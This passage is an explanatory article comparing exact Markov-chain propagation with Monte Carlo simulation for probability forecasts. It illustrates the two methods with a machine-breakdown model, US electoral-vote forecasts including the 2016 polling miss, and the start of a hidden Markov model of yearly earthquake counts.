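# Computing a forecast's full probability distribution or sampling it: exact propagation and Monte Carlo compared

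## Two ways to compute a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives a probability for every possible value of some future quantity, such as the number of electoral votes a candidate will win or the number of machines out of order next Friday. Most such forecasts come from a probabilistic model, a set of rules for the chance of each thing that can happen next. The rules usually cover one short step, but the forecast is about the combined result of many steps. There are two standard ways to compute it. Exact propagation updates the full set of probabilities one step at a time, using ordinary arithmetic and no random numbers. Monte Carlo estimates the probabilities by simulating many random futures and counting how often each outcome occurs. Exact propagation is exact only for the given model, so if the model is wrong, both methods reproduce its mistake.

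The arithmetic belongs to the theory of Markov chains, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. Spedicato (2017), in *Discrete Time Markov Chains with R*, lists applications in linguistics (Markov's own), Google's original search algorithm, the study of HIV severity and research on social mobility. Systematic simulation came later. According to a Carnegie Mellon University course handout, *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation, or, "Monte Carlo"* (2024), the physicist Enrico Fermi began simulating the interactions of neutrons with atomic nuclei in 1935, using pencil, paper and tables of random numbers. He returned to simulation in the early 1940s to study chain reactions in designs for atom bombs. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam realized that the new electronic computers could run such simulations. He developed the idea with John von Neumann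 under the code name "Monte Carlo", which Nicholas Metropolis suggested after the casino in Monaco.

### States and transitions

A stochastic process is a system that changes over time at least partly by chance. Mathematically, it is a sequence of random quantities X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, one per time step, where Xₜ is the state of the system at step t. The state is all the information about the system at that step that the model uses to compute the probabilities of what comes next. The state space is the set of all states the model allows, and n is the number of states in it.

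That definition contains an assumption, the Markov property. Given the present state, the earlier history makes no further difference to the probabilities of the next one:

Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i and all earlier states) = Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i)

The vertical bar means "given that". A textbook chapter, *Markov Chains*, uses R. A. Howard's image of a frog jumping from lily pad to lily pad. The chance of each landing place depends on the pad where the frog sits now, not on how it got there. Whether a real system fits this picture depends on how much information the modeler includes in the state. If a machine that broke down last week is more likely to break down again, the state must record the recent breakdown as well as whether the machine is working now, which makes the state space larger.

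With n states there are n × n one-step probabilities, and the transition matrix P is the table that holds them. Its entry (i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step. Each row therefore covers all the possible next states from one starting point, and adds up to 1. Take a machine that is either working (state 1) or broken (state 2), and let one step be one day:

| | Working tomorrow | Broken tomorrow |
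|---|---|---|
| Working today | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Broken today | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the machine works today, and its owner wants to know about the third day from now. Three days is the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is made, and h is the horizon in steps. The answer is a predictive distribution, which gives a model's probability for each possible value of a future quantity and in this case consists of only two numbers.

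### Carrying the distribution forward

Let p(t) be the row of n numbers whose i-th entry, pᵢ(t), is the probability that the system is in state i at step t. To be in state j one step later, the system must be in some state i now and then move from i to j. That combination has probability pᵢ(t) × Pᵢⱼ. Different values of i exclude one another, so their probabilities add:

pⱼ(t+1) = p₁(t)P₁ⱼ + p₂(t)P₂ⱼ + … + pₙ(t)Pₙⱼ

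Doing this for every j is the same as multiplying a row vector by a matrix, so the rule can be written as p(t+1) = p(t)P. The online textbook page *Probability Distributions* also derives it from the law of total probability. Repeating the step h times gives p(h) = p(0)Pʰ.

The machine starts in state 1 with certainty, so p(0) = (1, 0). By hand:

Day 1: (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.5, 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5) = (0.9, 0.1)

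Day 2: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = (0.86, 0.14)

Day 3: (0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5, 0.86 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.5) = (0.844, 0.156)

The model gives a 15.6% chance that the machine is broken on day 3. Each further step moves this figure 60% of the remaining way toward one sixth. By day 10 the forecast is within 0.00002 of that limit, and today's condition hardly affects it. *The markovchain Package* (Spedicato, Kang and colleagues) gives the general condition for such a limit: every state must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not be locked into a fixed cycle.

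There is a slower way to reach 0.156, and it explains why the quick one works. A path is one complete sequence of states. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and, as lecture notes from Rutgers University show, summing over all the paths that end in a given state yields the same number as the matrix formula. Four paths leave the machine broken on day 3:

- working, working, broken: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
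- working, broken, broken: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045
- broken, working, broken: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005
- broken, broken, broken: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

They add up to 0.156. But the number of paths doubles every day, so a horizon of h days has 2ʰ paths. For 30 days that is more than a billion, while propagation takes only 30 rounds of four multiplications. Propagation needs less work because it merges paths that reach the same state. For example, the machine can be working on day 2 because it stayed working throughout (probability 0.81) or because it broke down and recovered (0.05). By the Markov property, the probabilities of what happens next are the same in both cases, so the two paths can be combined into a single probability of 0.86 without changing the forecast. Exact propagation does this for every state at every step, so it needs only n numbers at a time, however long the horizon.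 Its weakness is that n, the number of states, can run to millions or more in realistic models.

### Simulating the same machine

A Monte Carlo forecast follows one machine through one possible future, called a run, without ever computing the vector p(t). In the procedure Spedicato describes, the computer draws the next state using the probabilities in the current state's row, goes to the new state's row, and draws again. In practice, each draw uses a random number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. A working machine keeps working if the number is below 0.9 and breaks otherwise. A broken machine is repaired if the number is below 0.5 and stays broken otherwise. With the draws 0.37, 0.95 and 0.62, the machine works on day 1, breaks on day 2 and is still broken on day 3, so the run counts as one "broken" outcome. After N runs, the share that ended with a broken machine estimates the probability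 p of that event.

The estimate is right on average, but any particular set of runs misses by some random amount, the sampling error. Its typical size follows in three steps. A single run contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and such a quantity has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add, which makes Np(1 − p) for the total count. Dividing the count by N divides the variance by N², leaving p(1 − p)/N, and the square root of that is the standard error:

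standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.156 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0036, so about 19 out of 20 such simulations would give an answer between 0.149 and 0.163. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and one more correct decimal takes a hundred times as many. To reduce the standard error to 0.0005, where the third decimal begins to be reliable, the owner would need about 527,000 runs of three draws each, while propagation produced all three decimals with twelve multiplications.

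The Carnegie Mellon University handout tests the formula in a small experiment. A million draws from the standard bell curve gave 0.027535 as the probability of a value between 0.8 and 0.9, compared with a nearly exact value of 0.027795. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which is an ordinary amount of chance error. For a one-dimensional problem like this, the handout recommends numerical calculation over simulation.

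The formula contains p and N but not n, so the standard error doesn't depend on the number of states. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, 2,500 runs bring the standard error of any single probability down to 0.01 or less, however many states the model has, though each run of a large model may take longer. Simulation also doesn't need the matrix P in written form. According to the handout, scientific models, such as weather and climate models, often define their probabilities only implicitly, through a program that can run forward. Sampling from such a program is easy, but writing down its probability distribution may be infeasible.

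### Small probabilities and long lists of outcomes

A standard error of 0.0036 is tolerable when the probability is 0.156 and useless when it is 0.0001. For rare events the relative error e, the standard error as a fraction of p, is the better measure. Dividing the formula above by p gives e = √((1 − p)/(Np)), and solving for N gives the number of runs:

N = (1 − p)/(p e²)

| Probability p | Runs for 10% relative error | Runs for 1% relative error |
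|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.156 | about 540 | about 54,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | about 10 million |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 10 billion |

The forecaster needs about 1/e² runs in which the event occurs, or roughly a hundred for 10% accuracy, and the rarer the event, the more total runs this takes. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, state that the required sample grows like 1/p, without bound, as p approaches zero. They name two remedies, both of which steer the runs toward the event and correct for the steering. Exact propagation avoids this problem because a small entry of p(t) takes as much arithmetic as a large one. For example, the chance that the machine is broken on every one of the next 20 days is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁹, or about one in 5.2 million. Plain simulation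 would take about 524 million runs to estimate that probability to within 10%.

Too few runs can also mislead. If an event has a chance of one in a million, 10,000 runs will contain no hits 99 times out of 100. The estimated probability is then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it, even though the estimate is wrong. A count of zero is better used to set an upper limit on the event's probability, p. If p were above about 3/N, the chance of no hits in N runs would be less than 5%, so 10,000 runs without a hit show only that p is probably below 0.0003. *Uncertainty quantification and confidence intervals for naive rare event estimators* compares the usual ways to calculate confidence intervals for rare events. The normal approximation and a common refinement of it, the Wilson interval, are not always valid, while the interval based on the exact distribution of the count is safe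 but wider than necessary.

When a forecaster wants all n probabilities rather than just one, the total absolute error is the sum, over all states, of the gap between estimated and true probability. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss*, give a short proof that its expected value is at most √((n − 1)/N). For each state, the average gap is at most the standard error of the estimate, √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N). The sum of these standard errors is largest when all n probabilities are equal, because the function √(x(1 − x)) is concave. Setting every pᵢ to 1/n gives n × √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)/N), which simplifies to √((n − 1)/N).

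With 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.01 for two states and 0.1 for 101 states. For 10,001 states it is 1, and a list with that much error is of little use, since the largest possible total error is 2. The bound describes the worst case, and a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on a few states is easier to estimate. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) shows that, however the samples are used, a number of order n/ε² is both sufficient and necessary to learn an arbitrary distribution over n outcomes to within ε, where ε is the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes. Exact propagation avoids this requirement because it computes the distribution directly from the matrix.

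Many practical questions can be answered without the list. If the outcome is a number, such as a total cost, we often need only the cumulative curve, which gives the probability of a value no higher than x for each x. The number of runs needed to estimate this curve to a given accuracy does not depend on n. By an inequality that Canonne quotes, the chance that the curve from N runs is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). With 10,000 runs, every point of the curve lies within 0.014 of its true value with 95% probability, even if the quantity can take infinitely many values.

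### Questions about the whole path

The vectors p(1), p(2) and p(3) describe the machine on single days, so they are not enough to find the probability of an event that involves all three days. The machine works on the three days with probabilities 0.9, 0.86 and 0.844. Multiplying these as if the days were independent gives a probability of 0.653 that it works on all three. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is higher because a machine that works today is more likely than average to work tomorrow.

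In a simulation such questions are no trouble. Each run is a complete path, and the program can record its total, its maximum or anything else about it. For exact propagation the remedy is to put the quantity into the state. If the question is how many days the machine will spend broken, the new state is a pair (s, z), where s is the machine's condition and z the number of broken days so far. Each step moves s with the old probabilities and raises z by one whenever the machine is broken. The pair has the Markov property again, so the old rule applies:

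| Condition, broken days so far | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Broken, 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| Working, 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.090 |
| Broken, 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Working, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Broken, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

Adding the probabilities of the rows with the same count gives the distribution of the total: 0.729 for no broken days, 0.171 for one, 0.075 for two and 0.025 for three. For a maximum, the extra entry is the highest value so far, and a step changes it only when the new value is higher.

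The device is common in reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to choose actions that earn reward. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it with the update z′ = z + r, where r is the reward of the latest step, and proves that decision rules based only on the current state and z can reproduce the behavior of rules that use the whole history. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), which concerns decisions that guard against the worst outcomes, the running total may be any real number, so the enlarged state space is infinite. To propagate such a total exactly, a forecaster has to round it to a grid first, and the result is exact only for the rounded model. Even when the totals are whole numbers, adding them can multiply the number of states by the number of possible totals.

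Computing the probability that an event happens at least once by the horizon takes less computation and requires no extra states. The modeler makes the target state absorbing, so the system can enter it but never leave. For the machine, this means replacing the second row of P, (0.5, 0.5), with (0, 1). Propagation then gives (0.9, 0.1), (0.81, 0.19) and (0.729, 0.271), so the probability of at least one breakdown within three days is 0.271, which matches the table. The daily increases, 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, are the probabilities that the first breakdown happens on day 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

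### Four kinds of error

Only the Monte Carlo forecast has sampling error. This error never disappears, but it shrinks predictably as the number of runs grows, and forecasters can estimate its size from the same runs, at least when the event occurs in enough of them.

Exact propagation has truncation error only when the calculation leaves something out. It may leave out unlikely states because the state space is infinite, as with the possible lengths of a queue with no upper limit, or because it is too large to store. When events can occur at any moment instead of once per step, a standard method uses an infinite sum, and the program can add only finitely many terms. The lost probability is easy to measure in simple cases. If the owner of the machine drops the last two rows of the table above on day 3, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.95, so the calculation understates any event's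 probability by at most 0.05. Simulation doesn't need to leave out states, because a run can reach any state the model allows.

Both methods have rounding error, because computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. In propagation every term is zero or positive, so rounding errors cannot grow through the cancellation of nearly equal numbers. After 1,000 steps with 1,000 states, the relative error is at most roughly one part in ten billion. However, if the last step computes a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ as 1 minus the probability of everything else, the result will be zero. Adding up the small entries directly avoids this. In a Monte Carlo forecast, the sampling error is normally much larger than the rounding error.

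Both methods have the same model error, the gap between the model and the world. If the machine's true daily chance of breaking down is 0.12 and not 0.1, the probability that it is broken on day 3 is 0.183 instead of 0.156. The difference of 0.027 is more than seven times the standard error of 10,000 runs. A transition probability is usually estimated as the share of observed moves out of a state that went to the other one, and the same formula as before gives the estimate's standard error. If the 0.1 came from records of 225 working days, its standard error is 0.02, so being wrong by 0.02 would be quite ordinary. An owner with records that short gains almost nothing by replacing 10,000 runs with a million, or with the exact answer. Another year of records would improve the forecast more.

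## Electoral votes: adding up state results

In a US presidential election, the candidate who wins a state's popular vote normally takes all of its electoral votes. There are 538 electoral votes, and 270 are enough to win. Maine and Nebraska award some of theirs by congressional district, but a simple model can ignore that and treat the election as 51 contests, one in each state and one in Washington, DC. A forecaster who has a win probability for each contest then needs to find the distribution of a candidate's electoral vote total. The contests can turn out in 2⁵¹ ways, or about 2.25 quadrillion. The Princeton Election Consortium, a forecasting site that the neuroscientist Sam Wang started in 2004, calculates that checking them all at a million per second would take more than 70 years.

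### One contest at a time

The merging of paths described in the previous section removes the difficulty. In this section "state" means a US state. What a Markov chain would call the state of the system is the running total of electoral votes, and each contest is one step. Let pₖ be the candidate's probability of winning contest k, vₖ the votes at stake there, and Tₖ the total after k contests. Kaplan and Barnett (2001), in *A New Approach to Estimating the Probability of Winning the Presidency*, give this recursion:

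Pr(Tₖ₊₁ = t) = (1 − pₖ₊₁) Pr(Tₖ = t) + pₖ₊₁ Pr(Tₖ = t − vₖ₊₁)

To have exactly t votes after the next contest, a candidate must either have t already and lose, or have t − vₖ₊₁ and win. The rule assumes the contests are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the probabilities in the others.

Take three states with 3, 4 and 5 votes, and a candidate who has a 0.8 chance in each and needs 7 votes to win. Before any contest the total is 0 with certainty. The recursion then gives:

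| Total votes | After the 3-vote state | After the 4-vote state | After the 5-vote state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.128 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.512 |

The last four rows of the final column add up to 0.896, the probability of winning. For the real election, the column has 539 entries, one for each total from 0 to 538. The 51 contests therefore require 51 × 539 = 27,489 updates, each with two multiplications and one addition.

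The recursion is a special case of convolution, the general rule for adding independent quantities. If two separate groups of states have vote distributions f and g, the probability of t votes in total is f(0)g(t) + f(1)g(t − 1) + … + f(t)g(0). Gonzalez (2016), in *Electoral vote distributions are Monoids*, wrote a short program that uses this rule. The program covers 56 contests because it lists the districts of Maine and Nebraska separately. Although it uses the general formula at every step, which takes about 145,000 multiplications each time, it finishes in 30 milliseconds.

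The same calculation can be written as a product of polynomials. Give each contest a bracket, (1 − p) + pxᵛ, in which x is only a placeholder and its exponent records the votes won. For the three states the product is

(0.2 + 0.8x³)(0.2 + 0.8x⁴)(0.2 + 0.8x⁵)

*Electoral vote distributions are polynomials*, a reply to Gonzalez, explains that each term in the full expansion takes one part from each bracket and so corresponds to one election outcome. The term's coefficient is the probability of that outcome, and its exponent is the vote total. Collecting terms with the same exponent adds up the probabilities of all outcomes with that total. For example, the coefficient of x⁷ is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. In *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation*, Wang uses this form for the Consortium's forecasts.

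Kaplan and Barnett show that a normal curve, which needs only a mean and a variance, can be a poor approximation to a sum of 51 independent quantities. Based on polls from early 2000, Al Gore had a 59% chance of winning California, which then had 54 electoral votes. The distribution of his total had two humps 54 votes apart, one for each result in California.

Simulation and convolution give the same answers for the same model, apart from sampling error. *Studying and Simulating US (And Other) Electoral College Elections* (Yen, Liu and Deng, 2020) gives the Democratic candidate the same probability of winning each state, equal to the party's 2020 share of the two-party vote. A thousand simulated elections put the chance of an electoral majority at 0.584, and the polynomial method gave 0.5897. The gap is about a third of the simulation's standard error.

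### When the polls miss together

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Kaplan and Barnett defend it by arguing that their state probabilities mostly reflect sampling error in separate polls. For instance, a candidate who leads 52 to 48 in a poll of 600 voters has about an 84% chance of really being ahead, and the sampling error in one state's poll is unrelated to the sampling error in another's. But polls also have other errors, which can affect many states at once. Pollsters may misjudge who will vote, or one candidate's supporters may be less willing to answer.

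Kaplan and Barnett also check the assumption of independence between states against past elections. In ten elections Massachusetts voted Democratic nine times and Minnesota eight, so if the states were independent, both would be expected to vote Democratic in 7.2 of them, and the actual number was seven. But with those totals the number could only be seven or eight, so the check could hardly have detected a correlation. Their results from September 2000 are better evidence. One large survey, with 600 likely voters in every state, gave Gore an expected 340 electoral votes with a standard deviation of 21, and a 99.99% chance of winning an election held then. Other state polls from the same month gave a median of 285. Kaplan and Barnett attribute the difference to the pollsters' sampling procedures. The difference of 55 votes is more than two and a half times the standard deviation, so the choice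 of procedure mattered more than all the uncertainty in the model.

The three-state example can include an error of this kind. Suppose the polls are equally likely to have missed in either direction, and the candidate's chance in each state is 0.95 if they missed in one direction and 0.65 if they missed in the other. The candidate's overall chance of winning each state is still 0.8.

| Votes won | Independent, all 0.8 | All 0.95 | All 0.65 | Average of the two swings |
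|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0001 | 0.0429 | 0.0215 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0.0960 | 0.0071 | 0.2389 | 0.1230 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0.3840 | 0.1354 | 0.4436 | 0.2895 |
| 12 | 0.5120 | 0.8574 | 0.2746 | 0.5660 |
| 7 or more | 0.8960 | 0.9928 | 0.7183 | 0.8555 |

The probability of winning falls from 0.896 to about 0.856, and losing all three states becomes almost three times as likely, even though the correlation between any two states is only 0.14.

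The effect can be much larger with 51 contests, because independent errors tend to cancel out and a shared error does not. Wang found that in 2004, shifting the margin between the candidates by one percentage point in every state changed the gap between their electoral totals by 30 votes, or about 15 votes for each candidate. On October 24, 2016, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton an 86.3% chance of beating Donald Trump. Gonzalez combined the site's own probabilities for the individual contests as if the contests were independent and got 99.3%, which cut Trump's chance from 13.7% to 0.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the treatment of correlation, since the inputs were the same.

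### Keeping the shared swing in an exact calculation

An exact calculation doesn't have to assume independence. It is enough that the contests are independent once the shared swing is known. The forecaster fixes a swing b, adds it to the polling margin in every state, recomputes the state probabilities and runs the recursion. After repeating this for a range of swings, the forecaster averages the results, with each swing weighted by its probability w(b):

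Pr(T = t) = sum over b of w(b) × Pr(T = t | b)

The last column of the table above is such an average over two swings. For a real election, a grid of 100 swings would need about 2.7 million updates, which is very little work for a computer. If the original state probabilities already allow for shared polling error, the forecaster must first remove it from the individual errors, or it will be counted twice.

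Several shared errors are harder to handle. FiveThirtyEight's 2016 model simulated a national polling error as well as errors by region and demographic group. In one simulation Clinton might do worse than expected across the Midwest, and in another white evangelicals might turn out heavily for Trump. RacetotheWH, another forecasting site, combined national, regional, state and demographic errors in the 50,000 simulations of its 2024 forecast.

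Suppose a model has one national error and one error for each of four regions, and each error can take 20 values. That makes 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations, and running the full recursion for every one would take about 88 billion updates. But each regional error affects only its own region, so for each national swing the forecaster can average over each region's error separately and then combine the four regional distributions by convolution. This takes about 20 million operations in all. An error in the polling of Latino voters affects states in every region, so it can't be averaged separately within each one. Each error of that kind multiplies the work of the exact calculation by 20, while in a simulation it adds one random draw per run and the arithmetic to apply it.

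A simulation also records the result in each state, while the exact distribution gives only the probability of each of the 539 possible totals. In 2020 FiveThirtyEight published a file of 40,000 simulated elections with the vote margin in every state. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) uses it to study how the model linked unlikely results in different states. Exact methods can also answer questions about how state results are related, but each question needs a separate calculation. For example, to find the distribution of the total if a candidate wins Florida, the forecaster sets Florida's probability to 1 and runs the recursion again. If the model includes a shared swing, the forecaster must also change the weights w(b), because a win in Florida makes a favorable swing more likely.

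In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman discuss a case from their 2020 forecast for *The Economist*, which also used 40,000 simulations. Joe Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of them and won the election in all of those. By the rule for zero counts in the previous section, the model's probability that Biden would lose the election if he won Ohio was below about 0.02%. More simulations could make this figure more precise, but Morris and colleagues doubted the model itself. They had fixed the correlations between states in advance from older data, and they wondered whether these high correlations and the thin tails of the error distribution made the event too unlikely. They saw no way to measure such small probabilities precisely.

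### A lead of 12 simulations

Simulation introduces sampling error, which became visible in a published forecast in 2024. Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, by then ran his model at the newsletter Silver Bulletin. He usually ran 40,000 simulations but ran 80,000 for the final forecast, according to The Independent. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Kamala Harris won 40,012 of them, or 50.015%, and Donald Trump won 39,718. The other 270 were ties, which would probably have gone to Trump in the House of Representatives.

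For a probability near one half, 80,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. Harris's lead over 50% was 0.015 points, less than a tenth of that, so her exact probability under the model could just as well have been slightly below 50%. Silver would have needed about 44 million runs to reduce the standard error to half the lead and establish that the lead was real.

That precision was unnecessary because the uncertainty about the polls was much larger. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes Silver's warning that polls are typically off by around 3 points, and that an error of this size could let one candidate win all seven battleground states. A 50% forecast therefore did not mean that the result would be close, and Trump went on to win all seven.

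### The forecasts of 2016

Before the 2016 election, most forecasters expected Clinton to win, but their probabilities differed widely. Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, describe high-profile predictions of about 90 percent and a lowest estimate of 71 percent. The sites with the highest estimates computed their forecasts in quite different ways.

The Princeton Election Consortium calculated the distribution exactly. For each state, Wang converted the median of recent polls and its standard error into a win probability, then multiplied out the polynomial. The result was a snapshot of what would happen if the polls were right. Wang (2016) explains in *The Presidential Meta-Analysis for 2016* that the snapshot nearly always gave one candidate a chance above 99%, so the site instead reported a second probability that allowed for a shared error.

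That second probability starts from the Meta-Margin, the amount by which all the polls would have to move, in the same direction, to produce an electoral tie. Wang then assumed that a single error b applied to every poll. Its distribution was a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, and a parameter σ set its typical size. Clinton would win if b did not wipe out the Meta-Margin. On November 6, two days before the election, Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, put the Meta-Margin at 2.6 points and the win probability at 98–99%. With a Meta-Margin of 2.6, the formula gives these probabilities:

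| Typical shared error σ, in points | Clinton's win probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | 97.6% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 68% |

So the Consortium allowed for a shared polling error but assumed it was small. Wang pointed out that over six presidential elections the median across-the-board error, toward either party, had been only 0.6 points. Wang accepted that 1.1 points would be a more reasonable value of σ, which gave 95%, but declined to change the calculation so late. Wang also noted that an error of 5 points would lower the result to FiveThirtyEight's, and saw no precedent for a miss that large against the front-runner. But six elections are very few for estimating how far polls can go wrong. Another argument was that movements of the Meta-Margin during the campaign revealed the correlated error, but they can reveal only the part that changes. If all the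 polls are wrong by the same amount from July to November, the Meta-Margin stays steady.

The news site HuffPost simulated the election 10 million times and gave Clinton a 98.0% chance of winning. The standard error of that figure is less than 0.005 percentage points. The model correlated state results using Democratic vote shares from 1932 to 2012, and it allowed for a national polling miss. However, HuffPost set the size of that miss from the uncertainty in its own average of national polls. That uncertainty can be small even if all the polls err in the same direction, so it is a poor guide to how far they might miss together. Before applying any national trend, the model gave Clinton a more than 99% chance of winning each of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but she lost all three.

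FiveThirtyEight also simulated the election, but with larger shared errors, and its final forecast gave Trump a 28.6% chance. Barnett, who had defended independence with Kaplan in 2001, roughly estimates how correlation affected that forecast in *Epic Fail?*, an article in *Chance* magazine. The site gave Trump a 23.0% chance in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the two states were independent, his chance of winning both would be 3.8%. But they had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections, and probabilities that match both this record and the two forecasts give 11.4%, three times as much.

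Barnett also made a forecast that treated the states as independent, using the state polls listed by Real Clear Politics. After pooling the polls in each state, Barnett ran more than 2,000 simulations, and Trump won 29% of them. The agreement with FiveThirtyEight is a coincidence. In these polls Trump's expected total was 258.8 electoral votes, about ten short of the 269 that would probably have been enough, so even independent errors could often make up the difference. The recursion would have given the exact answer in fewer steps than the number of random draws in the simulations.

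| Forecast | Computing method | Shared polling error | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | Exact distribution, then a formula | One national error, typically below 1 point | 98–99% |
| HuffPost | 10 million simulations | Historical correlations, national miss set from its own poll average | 98% |
| FiveThirtyEight | Simulation | National, regional and demographic errors | 71% |
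| Barnett, from Real Clear Politics polls | More than 2,000 simulations | None | 71% |

The computing method does not explain these differences. If Wang had simulated the same model 10,000 times with σ at 0.5, he would have gotten 99.3% again, with a standard error of less than a tenth of a point. If he had kept the exact calculation but raised σ to 4 points, he would have gotten 72%, almost the same as FiveThirtyEight's figure. The Consortium calculated its distribution of electoral votes exactly, but its model allowed for very little shared error in the polls. The polls did err together, and Drew Linzer, another forecaster, wrote in Votamatic's *Polling Analysis and Election Forecasting* that the errors in the state polls were massive and nearly all in Trump's direction.

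Forecasters who use simulation and model the correlation between states can still treat other correlated errors as independent. *Election forecasting updating error* (Gelman, 2016) describes a forecast that included correlations between the states' errors. When Gelman and a colleague updated it with early-voting tallies, they treated the tallies as separate pieces of evidence, although their errors were also correlated. The update gave them what Gelman calls "a false feeling of near-certainty".

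One election cannot prove a 99% probability wrong, but Wang acknowledged an error the day after the vote. In *Looking ahead*, Wang (2016) wrote that the estimate of the correlated error had been too small by a factor of five, and that this explained why the Princeton Election Consortium's 99% was higher than the probabilities at other sites. In a fuller account on the Consortium's website that December, Wang traced the mistake to July, when the value of σ for the final weeks had seemed a minor detail of the model. Wang had set it below one point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four, although both sites had very similar estimates of Clinton's lead. For future elections, Wang planned to stop emphasizing win probabilities and report the lead with its uncertainty, as in "two percentage points, plus or minus two percentage points".

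## Earthquake counts: forecasting from hidden states

Nobody observes a shared polling error directly, but it affects every poll. In an election it has roughly one value, but in many other problems the unseen quantity changes over time, and forecasters have to estimate its present value from past data before they can predict. A textbook example uses the number of major earthquakes (magnitude 7 or greater) worldwide each year from 1900 to 2006. *Preliminaries*, the first chapter of a book by Walter Zucchini and Iain MacDonald, lists the counts, which range from 6 in 1986 to 41 in 1943.

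If earthquakes occurred independently at a constant average rate, the yearly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The counts have a mean of 19.4 and a variance of 51.6, so they vary far too much to be Poisson. High and low years also cluster. Every year from 1942 to 1950 had more than 25 major earthquakes, and no year after 1976 had more than 20.

### Three hidden states

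A hidden Markov model accounts for both facts. *Hidden Markov models* (Zucchini and MacDonald, 2009) defines it as a model in which a hidden state follows a Markov chain and each observation depends only on the hidden state at that time. In the earthquake model, the hidden state is a level of seismic activity, and each year's count has a Poisson distribution with the mean for that level. The levels are estimated from the counts alone, without a theory of how earthquakes happen.

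*Estimation by direct maximization of the likelihood* (Zucchini and MacDonald, 2009) fits such a model with three states, by searching for the parameters that make the observed counts most probable:

| Hidden state | Mean count per year | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | Long-run share of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.146 | 0.955 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 19.721 | 0.050 | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.405 |
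| 3 | 29.714 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 0.152 |

The three middle columns are the transition matrix, called G here because P has another meaning below. The fitted model's variance is 50.7, close to the observed 51.6.

The counts are generally not a Markov chain. A count of 16 after ten quiet years suggests state 1, while the same count after ten years in the twenties suggests state 2, so the forecasts should differ. The hidden state does have the Markov property, but nobody knows its value. A forecaster can instead carry forward the probability of each of the three hidden states given all the counts so far. These probabilities contain everything in the record that matters for the forecast.

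### The forward algorithm

The forward algorithm updates the three probabilities once a year. It starts in 1900 with the long-run shares, and each round has three steps:

1. Weight: multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the new count in that state.
2. Normalize: divide the three products by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Move: multiply the result by G to get the probabilities for next year.

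The first two steps apply Bayes' rule, and the third is the exact propagation described in the first section. For example, in the last round, the model used the counts up to 2005 to assign the three states probabilities of 0.947, 0.032 and 0.021 for 2006. That year had 11 major earthquakes.

| Hidden state | Probability before the count | Probability of 11 earthquakes | Product | Probability after the count |
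|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.0992 | 0.0939 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.0120 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

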